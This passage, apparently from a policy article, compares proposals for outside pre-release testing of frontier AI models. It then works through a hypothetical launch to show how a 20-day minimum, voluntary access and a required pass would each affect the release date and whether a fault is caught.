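| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | No fixed point | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | European Commission | Possible fines if the company has breached the AI Act |
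| June 2026 US order | Companies that volunteer | Before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days | Federal agencies | No stated penalty |
| Amodei's plan | Developers above a computing threshold | Before release, and later also before training or internal use | Not specified | An agency or licensed testers | The government can block the model |
| OpenAI's November plan | All frontier developers | At each capability threshold | Until safeguards are adequate | Not specified | Not specified |
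| Coordinated pausing | Participants, or all developers if it becomes law | When a model fails a test | Until safeguards are adequate | The developers or a shared auditor | Public pressure, contract penalties or legal ones |

### One launch under three rules

Suppose a company finishes a release candidate at the start of working day 1, and a rival launches on day 5. Without a rule, the company would launch on day 6. The candidate has a serious fault that outside testers need 12 working days to find. The company then needs four days to repair it, and the testers need two more to check the repair.

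The first rule sets a minimum of 20 working days from the testers' first access. The second is voluntary, and the company offers only five days because of the rival's launch. The third sets no minimum, but testers must finish their work and give a pass. The table shows the launch day under each rule in three situations, assuming the company repairs any fault it learns about.

| Rule | Testers have full access | Testers get a quarter of the access they need | Testers start 15 days late |
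|---|---|---|---|
| 20-day minimum | Day 21, fault repaired | Day 21, fault missed | Day 36, fault repaired |
| Five days of voluntary access | Day 6, fault missed | Day 6, fault missed | Day 6, no test |
| Required pass | Day 19, fault repaired | Day 61, fault repaired | Day 34, fault repaired |

The rival's launch affects the company's launch date only under the voluntary rule. Under the 20-day minimum, the company can't launch sooner by hurrying the testers, but it also gains nothing by helping them. Under the required pass, giving testers good access brings the launch forward by 42 days, so the company has a strong reason to do it.

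The required pass performs best here partly because the example assumes that testers will keep a company waiting until day 61. Real testers would face complaints from the company, its customers and perhaps politicians. The studies of drug approval suggest that regulators feel more pressure over a visible delay than over a fault that nobody has found. A required pass also fails if the tests can't detect the fault. Testers might then approve the model on day 8, and the company would launch it on day 9.

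A law could combine the two stronger rules by requiring both a pass and at least 20 days of testing for a substantially new model. With full access, the company would launch on day 21, two days later than under the required pass alone. If the testers needed more than, say, 40 days, they would have to publish their reasons, and the company could ask a court to review them. These conditions would make it harder for officials to hold back a model for political reasons, without forcing them to approve it before the tests were complete.
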